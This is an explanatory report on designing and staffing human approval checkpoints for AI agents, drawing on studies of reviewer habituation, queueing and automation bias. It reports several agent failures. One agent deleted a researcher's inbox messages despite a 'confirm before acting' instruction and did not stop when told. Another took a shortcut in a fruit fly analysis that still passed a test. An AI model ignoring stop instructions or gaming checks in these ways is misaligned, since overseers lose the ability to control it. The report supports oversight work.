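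A company can use the rule to decide how much to spend on reviewing a submission to a regulator. If 2% of the agent's submissions contain a serious mistake that costs €1 million, and an expert would catch half of these mistakes, the review is worth up to €10,000 per document. The company can therefore afford to give the expert several days to review each document, instead of just asking someone to click a button to approve it.

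A database correction is reversible only if the system saves the old value and somebody notices any mistake before other systems copy it. If the company cannot arrange this, a person should approve each correction before the agent makes it.

### Where published schemes disagree

Many published schemes start from an autonomy level, a number for how independently the whole agent works. Different schemes can give different numbers to the same agent, such as an accounts agent that works alone except that it asks before sending any email or payment.

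- It is at level 4 of 5 in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute that defines each level by the user's role. The five roles are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.
- It is at T2, on a scale from T0 to T4, in the draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Hsu is a former head of the US national bank regulator.
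- It is at level 1, on a scale from 0 to 5, in the scheme for software work by Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.
- IMDA has four levels of human involvement, and the agent best fits the second, in which the person and the agent collaborate.

A manager who hears that a supplier's agent is "level 4" learns very little without knowing which scale it refers to. On Osmani's scale, level 4 means many agents working in parallel.

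Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to ranking agents on any single scale, because a weak model can hold broad credentials and a strong one may have no power to act. They would consider separately how much authority the agent has, how long it keeps working and how directly it affects the world. Hsu and colleagues give a supporting example, in which a fully autonomous agent that can only read data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They therefore add a second scale of twelve action classes, from reading data, through moving funds and filing with a regulator, to creating other agents.

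Schemes that classify single actions are more useful for placing approvals, but they disagree too.

| Action | Stricter | More permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting a password | *Beyond the Black Box*: highest of three risk tiers | Dayos: automatic, with audits |
| Sending an email | IMDA: irreversible, so a person should approve it | Hsu and colleagues: "hard to reverse", three classes below a regulatory filing |
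| Changing code in a file | Tencent: approval, valid for one session | Magentic-UI: no approval if the code is harmless |
| Changing a calendar | *Do I Need the Cloud?*: highest tier for cancelling an outsider's meeting and notifying everyone | IMDA: a wrongly scheduled meeting is easy to move |
| Releasing code that is easy to test but hard to withdraw | Dayos: forbidden to the agent | Yoon: delegated to the agent |

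Some of these conflicts come from how a scheme identifies an action. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) sorts tools by keywords, a method it describes as heuristic, and puts changing a password in the same tier as deleting an account. Dayos knows more about its own password resets, because the agent proposes a fix, the employee confirms it, and somebody can reverse the change later. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an agent that uses a web browser, has a language model judge whether an action is harmful and tells it to ask a person when unsure.

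The disagreement over releasing code is more fundamental. In *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a newsletter from the software company PostHog, Yoon (2026) asks whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. Yoon would delegate work that is easy to check even when mistakes are hard to undo, whereas IMDA recommends that a person approve irreversible actions. In the break-even rule, good automatic tests lower *p*, so Yoon may well be right that a person adds little for ordinary software. But tests do not lower *L*, so a company should hesitate to use Yoon's rule where an undetected fault could stop a factory.

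IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should need approval, but it also describes a more independent kind of agent that requests approval only for payments above a set amount. A company can reasonably use the second approach for small invoices. Published lists are most useful for finding actions that a company forgot to rate, and it should base the ratings on its own systems and losses.

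### Common mistakes

#### Rating the task

Settling an invoice dispute can involve both searching warehouse records and sending a payment, which carry different risks. If a company rates the whole task as low risk, the payment goes out unchecked, but if it rates the task as high risk, a clerk has to approve the searches too. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) avoids this by setting autonomy separately for each kind of action. For example, an agent that removes fraudulent emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a real message.

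A tool's name can be too broad a basis for deciding whether an action needs approval, because the same tool might fetch one record or export the whole database. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) therefore rates each call to a tool together with the call's details.

Ratings for whole agents are useful before launch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates an agent on features such as its autonomy, its reach and the sensitivity of its data. MSD, the drugmaker known as Merck in the United States, uses five levels of agency to decide how much internal review a new agent needs, according to its case study in IMDA's framework. Neither rating shows when the agent should stop and ask for approval.

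Rating actions one by one can miss harmless actions that combine into a harmful one. For example, an agent that reads contracts and emails suppliers could send one supplier another's prices. Hsu and colleagues describe a chain in which one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it, so that together they do something none of them could do alone. The company therefore also has to rate combinations of actions, at least those that end in a payment, a message or a deletion.

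#### Overlooking inherited permissions

Many agents work through an employee's account. IMDA's rule of thumb is that a person should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This limit is sensible, but it can still allow broad access. An agent that operates a clerk's computer and browser can do anything the clerk can do there, which may include changing a supplier's bank details. If the agent's job is to settle disputes, a list of its actions based on the job description would omit that one.

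The list of actions to consider should be based on what the agent's credentials allow it to do. Hsu and colleagues mention a case in which a policy gives an agent read-only access but its login also lets it write. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) divide an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They point out that ordinary access control covers only the data.

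OWASP, an industry body that tracks software security risks, recommends removing permissions an agent doesn't need. Zeltser quotes its advice that an agent that summarises emails should not have permission to send or delete them. Bolling (2026) reports in *When the machine should stop and call a human* that OWASP recently moved "excessive agency" from sixth to third place on its list of the most serious risks in AI applications. Removing a permission takes less work than reviewing its use, since nobody has to approve an action the agent cannot take.

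#### Asking for approval of everything

Some products have modes that request approval for every action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this in the restricted mode of Google's Gemini CLI, while Cursor, another coding tool, can ask only when it estimates a high risk. If an agent takes 40 actions in each of 100 disputes a day, requesting approval for every action produces 4,000 prompts a day, which cost €16,000 to review at €4 each. Requesting approval only for the email and the payment in each dispute produces 200 prompts a day, which cost €800.

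Most of the additional prompts would be for actions that could do almost no harm. Of the 968 tools that *Beyond the Black Box* sorted, 920 only read or searched, and 21 were in the highest risk tier. These figures don't show how often agents use each tool, but they suggest that requiring approval for a short list of actions can cover most of the danger.

The unnecessary prompts also make the necessary ones less effective, because people start to approve without reading. If this cuts the catch rate in the ordering system from 13.6% to 5%, a review that used to gain $2.80 loses $1.50. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues reclassify the agent from T2 to the more autonomous T3, whatever its settings require. Osmani warns that tired users also give the agent far broader access than it needs just to stop the prompts.

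Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tries to limit how often its coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks developers for approval. According to IMDA's case study, CodeBuddy reads files without asking, and a developer's approval to edit them lasts for the session. A developer can also permanently approve a type of command for a project, such as one that downloads documentation. If a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask again.

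## Setting up checkpoints and staffing them

Once a company has decided which actions need a person's approval, it has to build the checkpoints and staff them. A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where the agent must wait until a person approves, corrects or refuses what it proposes. The definition in *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) also includes pauses for clarification, so an agent can use a checkpoint to ask for a missing contract.

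### The parts of a checkpoint

In the dispute over the air filters, the manufacturer might specify the payment checkpoint like this:

| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any payment above €800 |
| Goal shown to the reviewer | Settle the supplier's bill for 500 filters |
| Proposed action | Pay €10,080 |
| Evidence | The bill, the delivery record and the current contract, each one click away |
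| Consequences | The supplier receives €1,920 less than it billed |
| Way to undo | The company can pay more later, but may not recover an overpayment |
| Who decides | An accounts employee who may approve this sum and did not assign the task |
| Waiting time | Four working hours, then the request goes to a named deputy |
| If nobody answers | No payment; the agent works on other disputes |
| Log | The proposal, the documents shown, the reviewer, the decision and reason, all times, and the payment system's own record |

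The trigger belongs in software outside the agent, because an agent may not follow an instruction to ask first. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and forwards, blocks or holds each call. A language model sorts the tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting files. When Yan simulated bans on whole categories, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Yan does not consider it reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A fixed limit of €800 avoids this problem, because the payment system only has to compare the amount with the limit.

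The trigger for a checkpoint also has to keep working when the agent changes its plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on a survey and interviews with software practitioners, recommends separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user asked for. An agent with permission to pay suppliers should still ask before paying one that has nothing to do with its task.

A reviewer's ability to catch errors depends largely on the evidence shown. If the screen showed only the agent's summary, the clerk would never see the amended price. The checkpoint should therefore fetch the contract directly from the contract system. Zhu and Cai likewise want evidence from outside the model's account of its success.

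The evidence given to reviewers also has to be quick to use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. Nearly all of the paper's evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods, so it may not apply to them.

Reviewers may also check more carefully if they know how often the agent is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reviewers seem to have been language models, not people. When they were told that 3% of drafts were wrong (the true rate was 30%), they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they were told the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. People may react less strongly, but showing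 them the agent's measured error rate takes very little effort.

If nobody answers a request for approval, the action should usually not happen. If silence counted as approval, an overloaded team would approve everything it had no time to read. There are exceptions. For example, if an agent finds an infected computer at night, waiting could do more harm than disconnecting it, so the company should decide beforehand that the agent may disconnect the computer and then alert someone. Approvals should also expire. If a clerk approves a payment on Monday and the supplier issues a credit note on Tuesday before the payment has gone out, the payment needs a new decision.

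The log is partly for checking the reviewers. Singapore's framework recommends auditing how effective human approvals are and adding automated monitoring, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. An auditor needs the log to show which documents the reviewer opened and how long the decision took, because a list of clicks on "approve" isn't enough to judge whether the approvals were effective.

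### Requests that come too late

An approval request can prevent an action only if it comes before the action. If the agent emails the filter supplier at 10:00 and requests approval at 10:01, the clerk can click "refuse", but the supplier already has the email. The request is then only a notification, which may help the company apologise sooner.

Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" on a real inbox. The instruction did not block the agent, which began deleting messages and did not stop when told to. Some of the messages were gone by the time the researcher intervened.

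This mistake is easy to make in a process with several irreversible steps. A checkpoint at the payment would not stop the earlier email in which the agent announces the deduction of €1,920. The company needs a checkpoint before the first step it cannot undo. It can find late checkpoints by clicking "refuse" at each one in a test system and checking whether anything has changed anyway. Sometimes it can also make the step reversible, for example by holding the agent's emails in an outbox for 30 minutes. A clerk who sees the request at 10:01 then still has time to stop the email.

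### Five ways to check an agent

A permission prompt asks a person to approve one action, while plan approval means a person decides on the whole plan before the agent starts. An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question, and people can watch it live or review its work afterwards.

| Method | What it can catch | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | A harmful action, before it happens | An interruption for every prompt | People approve out of habit, or the action looks harmless on its own |
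| Plan approval | A misunderstood goal or a missing step | One longer reading before the start | The agent meets something the plan did not foresee |
| Stop started by the agent | Missing or ambiguous information | Occasional questions and waiting | The agent guesses without treating it as a guess |
| Live monitoring | An agent that is stuck or going off course | Someone's continuous attention | The agent acts faster than a person can follow |
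| Review afterwards | Wrong results, and patterns across many cases | Reading long records | The harm may already be done |

Permission prompts are the most common safeguard and the one that most easily loses its effect through overuse. Vidmar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why* that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of prompts by one company count and 97% by another. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the only alternative to constant requests tended to be automated review by AI, which users could not always control.

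Yan compared three oversight arrangements in an experiment in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

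| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Screening by a model | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules set in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", so most decisions still required a prompt. Participants then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything individually. The experiment doesn't show why. Not all of these actions were harmful, since most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport. The result still suggests that a rule saves attention only if it decides an action without a prompt, so companies should use "allow" and "never" wherever they can.

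Approving a plan takes one decision instead of many, but it doesn't let the user review choices that come up later. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, the web agent that asks before risky actions. When asked to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes, the agent assumed that the user lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay different prices. Only two of the 12 participants noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

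Participants liked such questions and preferred to get several at once. But an agent that asked about every small choice would be as tiresome as one that requested permission for everything. Agents also won't ask when they treat a guess as a fact.

For the filter dispute, it would make sense to have a person approve the agent's plan, approve the email and the payment before they go out, and review a sample of closed cases. Watching the agent look up warehouse records would add little.

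### Whether people find errors in an agent's record

Reviewing an agent's work usually means reading a record of its steps. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people do this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

In one study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent as it worked. Putting a pizza in an online shopping cart went wrong in one of nine completed attempts, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site in five of ten, and calculating the price of an aquarium visit in ten of 12. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

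The pizza error is a good reason not to rely on the agent's own log. A participant had added side dishes to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. Participants judged finished answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, or a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

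| Summary | Wrong answers identified | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The reasons participants gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but hides an error within a step.

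For the last study, the team built a display around the specification and linked each item to the relevant screenshot or text. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had about five minutes per answer.

With the new display, accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

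The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy improved only because participants accepted two correct answers that had been rejected with the old display. The new display therefore made reviewers faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

The study used only one agent, and the researchers wrote the annotations by hand, so an automatic version might do worse. Reviewers may also take less care in everyday work, as several participants said they would. A company that buys a clearer review screen should measure how many errors reviewers catch with it, because their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

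### Fieldwork in a fruit fly laboratory

A correct answer can hide a mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory where scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent all of them.

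By chance, that fly moved at about the average speed, so the result fell within the range the test allowed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. An accounts agent could make the same kind of mistake by taking a price from an outdated order in a month when the price had not changed. A reviewer who checked only the sum would approve the payment, and the method would fail once the price changed.

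The laboratory's lead researcher also had a quick check for an analysis of the flies' legs. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so the line showing one leg's position should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something is wrong. Passi and Singh recommend building live monitoring around a few cues like this instead of a scrolling log. In one example they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about presidents' birthplaces, leaving a record of 7,230 words that would take about half an hour to read.

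But a reviewer who relies on a cue can also miss an error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting the numbering, every label shifts by one video frame. The analysis is then wrong, even though the legs still alternate on the plot.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, observation of what it does, control over what it may do, and intervention in time. In the products they have observed, builders emphasise intervention, for example with pause buttons and approval prompts, although intervention depends on the other three components.

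They give three pieces of advice to companies that deploy agents:

- Before adopting an agent, secure access to its logs and the right to an independent assessment. Define what counts as an incident, and include right answers that the agent reached by a wrong method.
- Give reviewers time, training, authority and the necessary expertise. Specify who may stop an agent, revoke its credentials, order a rerun or contest a result, and treat this as part of the person's job.
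- Organise oversight at several levels, with controls for individual users, review practices for teams and audits for the whole organisation.

The advice is plausible, but the fieldwork does not test it. The laboratory exists partly to find agents' mistakes, and its scientists have more time to look for them than most office staff do. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of developers and the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the agreement between these works on the limits of human oversight is not independent confirmation.

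### How many reviewers a company needs

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, 10% of them need approval, and each approval takes 3 minutes. Reviewing these 200 actions takes 10 hours a day. If an employee can review attentively for six hours a day, the company needs two reviewers. If 40% of the actions need approval, reviewing all 800 takes 40 hours a day and the company needs seven reviewers.

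Three minutes may not be enough. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants took about 3.8 minutes per answer and still accepted almost half of the wrong ones. At that speed, 200 requests take nearly 13 hours, which is too much for two people.

The averages also hide the waiting. Two reviewers with 12 hours between them are busy 83% of the time if they have 10 hours of work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard queueing formula to such teams. The average wait before a review starts is

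*W* = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *v*) / 2 × *s*.

Here *ρ* is the share of the team's time in use, and *s* is the average time the team needs per request. The quantity *v* measures how much reviews vary in length and equals their variance divided by the square of their average. The model treats the team as one fast reviewer, so for two people who take 3 minutes each, *s* is 1.5 minutes. With *v* at 1, the average wait is 5 × 1 × 1.5, or 7.5 minutes.

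If the share of actions that need approval rises from 10% to 11.5%, the reviewers are busy 96% of the time and the wait grows to about 35 minutes. At 12% they have no spare time, and in the model the queue grows without limit. The wait also depends on how much review times vary. If 95% of reviews took 1.6 minutes and 5% took half an hour, the average review would still take about 3 minutes, but the wait at the original workload would be about 20 minutes instead of 7.5.

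The formula assumes that requests arrive at random while the reviewers are at work. If the agents also run at night, the company has to staff a night shift, or the team starts each morning with a backlog. If one of the two reviewers is ill, the other can handle 120 of the 200 requests, which leaves 80 for the next day.

A long queue also affects the quality of review. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it is rational for busy reviewers to let more low-risk work through unchecked and to spend less time on the rest. The chance that a mistake remains after *r* minutes of review is

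*m*(*r*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × e^(−*kr*),

where *b* is the chance before review, *a* is the part that no review can remove, and *k* is the reviewer's skill. Suppose 10% of an agent's drafts contain a mistake, 2% contain one that reviewers can't find, and *k* is 0.5 per minute. After a 3-minute review, 3.8% still contain a mistake. Cutting the review to 1 minute raises this to 6.9%, while extending it to 6 minutes lowers it only to 2.4%.

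People have to repair the mistakes that review misses. If each repair takes two hours, the average draft in this example requires 3 minutes of review plus 0.038 × 120 minutes of repair, or about 7.5 minutes in total. The agent saves time only if people would have needed longer than that to do the task themselves.

These results come from a model, but they suggest that a company should decide in advance what to do when the review queue gets too long. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight becoming overloaded faster than people can intervene as one of the failures to expect. Slowing the agents down is safer than relying on tired reviewers to speed up without missing more problems.

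Some checks don't need a person each time. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that validates an analyser against reference standards and then doesn't recheck it at every use. The manufacturer could do the same with a program that compares each billed price with the current contract. This works because the program's task, unlike the agent's, never changes.

### The 15-minute clinical trial report

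At the Reuters event in April 2026, J&J's Jim Swanson also said that a clinical trial report can traditionally take 700 to 900 hours. With AI, that had gone from "700 hours to about 15 minutes", according to Reuters' *J&J sees AI halving the time to generate drug development leads*. The article does not mention how long people then spend checking the report.

If checking takes 40 hours, the whole job takes 40.25 hours, and more than 99% of that is review. Producing the report is then about 17 times faster than before, though counting only the 15 minutes of drafting would give a factor of 2,800. If checking takes 200 hours, it is only 3.5 times faster. A model that drafted the report in 5 minutes would barely change the total time.

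A person who reviews for six hours a day needs nearly seven working days to check a single report. In that time, the agent could draft more than a hundred others during office hours, so the number of qualified reviewers determines how many reports the company can finish.

A company can't easily staff these checkpoints with junior employees. As *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out, judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing the analysis. A reviewer may also have to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished work that its author would have developed while writing it.

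### How much of the saved time goes into checking

Several surveys have asked workers about this, but most come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. For *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), Glean, which sells software that gives AI tools access to company information, surveyed 6,000 full-time computer workers in the United States, Britain and Australia. The workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours making it usable.

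Only part of the 6.4 hours is checking. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes 2.2 hours to supervising output, 1.7 to debugging mistakes and 2.3 to giving the AI context. Supervision takes up a fifth of the 11 hours saved, or about 35% with debugging included. Vidmar subtracts all 6.4 hours from the 11 and gets a net gain of 4.6, but some workers may already have subtracted that time when they estimated the saving.

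Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, found a similar figure in a survey of 3,200 employees. About 37% of the time saved went on correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output, Quartz reports. In a survey by the document software company Foxit, office workers estimated that AI saved them 3.6 hours a week but that they spent 3 hours and 50 minutes checking its work, a net loss of 14 minutes, according to Slashdot.

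The time savings may be smaller than the vendors' surveys suggest. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 25% of recent users said AI had saved them less than an hour and 31% said one to two hours. Some difference is to be expected, because the Bureau surveyed workers of all kinds, while Glean surveyed people who spend most of their day at a computer.

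In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of the use of coding agents, 55% of 299 respondents reported dealing with colleagues' work that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. A company that plans staff only for its official checkpoints will not account for this time.

All these figures are people's own estimates, which can be badly wrong. *Counting the Bandages* mentions a study by the AI research organisation METR in which developers' estimates of how much AI had sped them up were off by about 40 percentage points. A company with well-designed checkpoints can measure review time directly, because its logs already show when each reviewer opened a request and when they decided.

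## How often reviewers miss agents' mistakes, and how to test them

To measure how often reviewers catch harmful requests, someone has to show them requests known to be harmful and count the refusals. Real harmful requests are usually too rare to measure this, and nobody knows how many went through unnoticed. A log can show that a reviewer spent eight seconds on a request, but not whether that reviewer would have stopped a harmful one.

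### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of reviewers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

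Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Because there were so many testers, the 95% interval is narrow, roughly 12% to 16%. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline fits the idea that people stop reading after many harmless prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the command appeared. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

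An automated check that Anthropic offers instead of the prompts stopped far more of the same commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside test in April 2026 in which the check missed more than Anthropic had reported.

The 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular company. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may have paid less attention than an employee would. But people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

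The same article includes data from real use, including the 97% approval rate for permission prompts mentioned earlier. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether. An approval rate doesn't measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, so these figures don't prove careless approval, though they are often taken as proof of it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. The rejection rate for the agent's plans, 39%, is more informative. Users evidently do read some of what the agent shows them, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach and not because they found a mistake.

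People did much better in two experiments described earlier, where bad items were common.

| Experiment | How common the bad items were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, group approving every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, both displays | 4 of 8 answers | 54% |

The experiments differ in other ways too. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action instead of a command, and those in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues spent about four minutes on each answer. Catch rates also varied widely by type of action. Among Yan's participants who reviewed every action, 21% let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, while 88% let it phone the airport, although nobody had asked for either. A single catch rate for all of an agent's actions can therefore be misleading.

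### Code reviewers over seven months

Habituation is the decline in attention as a person sees many similar requests, nearly all harmless. A session of a few hours can't show whether it builds up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in records of public software projects from January to July 2025. The study followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews.

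The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten groups, from earliest to latest. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last. The average number of inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The 14.5-point gap is between the two extremes. Yu and colleagues also split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more lenient, 28% became stricter and the rest did not change.

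#### Whether the agents simply improved

The companies that make the agents updated them during those months. If the code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. Yu and colleagues looked at several kinds of evidence on this, but none is decisive.

The agents' later proposed changes were about the same size as their earlier ones, but a better agent can write better code of the same length.

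Approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient in general. But the pattern also fits the rival explanation that the agents had improved.

A statistical model that separated each reviewer's experience from the calendar date gives a stronger argument. Experience predicted approval, but the date hardly did. If the agent had been improving, newcomers should also have approved more of its work over time. Still, half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, and reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the two effects can't be separated cleanly with this data.

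Reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of less careful inspection, but good code also needs fewer comments. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. Counting the defects found later in approved code would be a better test of whether reviewers had become less careful.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) analyses the same reviews. The two papers share authors and data, so the second is not an independent replication. It reports that the average reviewer's approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%, and describes this as a small effect, about a quarter of the standard deviation of the changes among reviewers. Reviewers left fewer comments, but the comments did not become significantly less varied, less technical or less constructive, and they stayed about the same length.

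Taken together, the papers make a modest loosening of review likely. They can't show whether any additional defects got through because of it.

### Experienced users interrupt more

Some people who stop approving each action still supervise the agent by interrupting it when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

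These users were moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy and argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. The data do show that many users who turn off approvals still pay some attention.

The interruption figures don't measure how well users spot mistakes. Nobody counted the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt, so the share they caught is unknown. About a third of the interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some happened because the user already had enough help. The increase in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% could mean that users had learned to recognise trouble, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks.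 The product starts everyone on manual approval by default, which exaggerates the apparent shift away from it.

The comparison also involves different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Even at the start, these heavy users may have supervised agents differently from occasional users.

Nearly all of these sessions also involved programming, where mistakes are easier to undo than a sent email or a payment. A company shouldn't use the February figures to justify no longer requiring approval for actions it can't reverse.

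### Why attentive people miss errors

#### Automation bias

People who accept a machine's suggestions too readily make two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect advice, as the accounts clerk does by approving €10,080 because the agent calculated it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not point out. The clerk might never look for a contract amendment because the agent raised no concern about the price. (*Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes the distinction from earlier research on people and applies it to language models.)

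In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be correct contradicted it.

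The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the same bias among people who use AI, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome, so a company can't assume that the figures from a flight simulator apply to its own reviewers.

A company can measure the bias directly if reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which concerns pathologists' use of AI, describes counting how often people abandon a correct initial judgment after seeing wrong advice. Suppose clerks calculate the amount owed before the agent's figure appears. If they start with the right amount in 50 test cases where the agent's figure is wrong, and switch to that figure in 12, they have abandoned 24% of their correct answers.

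Deciding first also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But it means doing part of the task twice, so it suits a few expensive decisions better than 200 routine payments a day.

#### Vigilance and rare events

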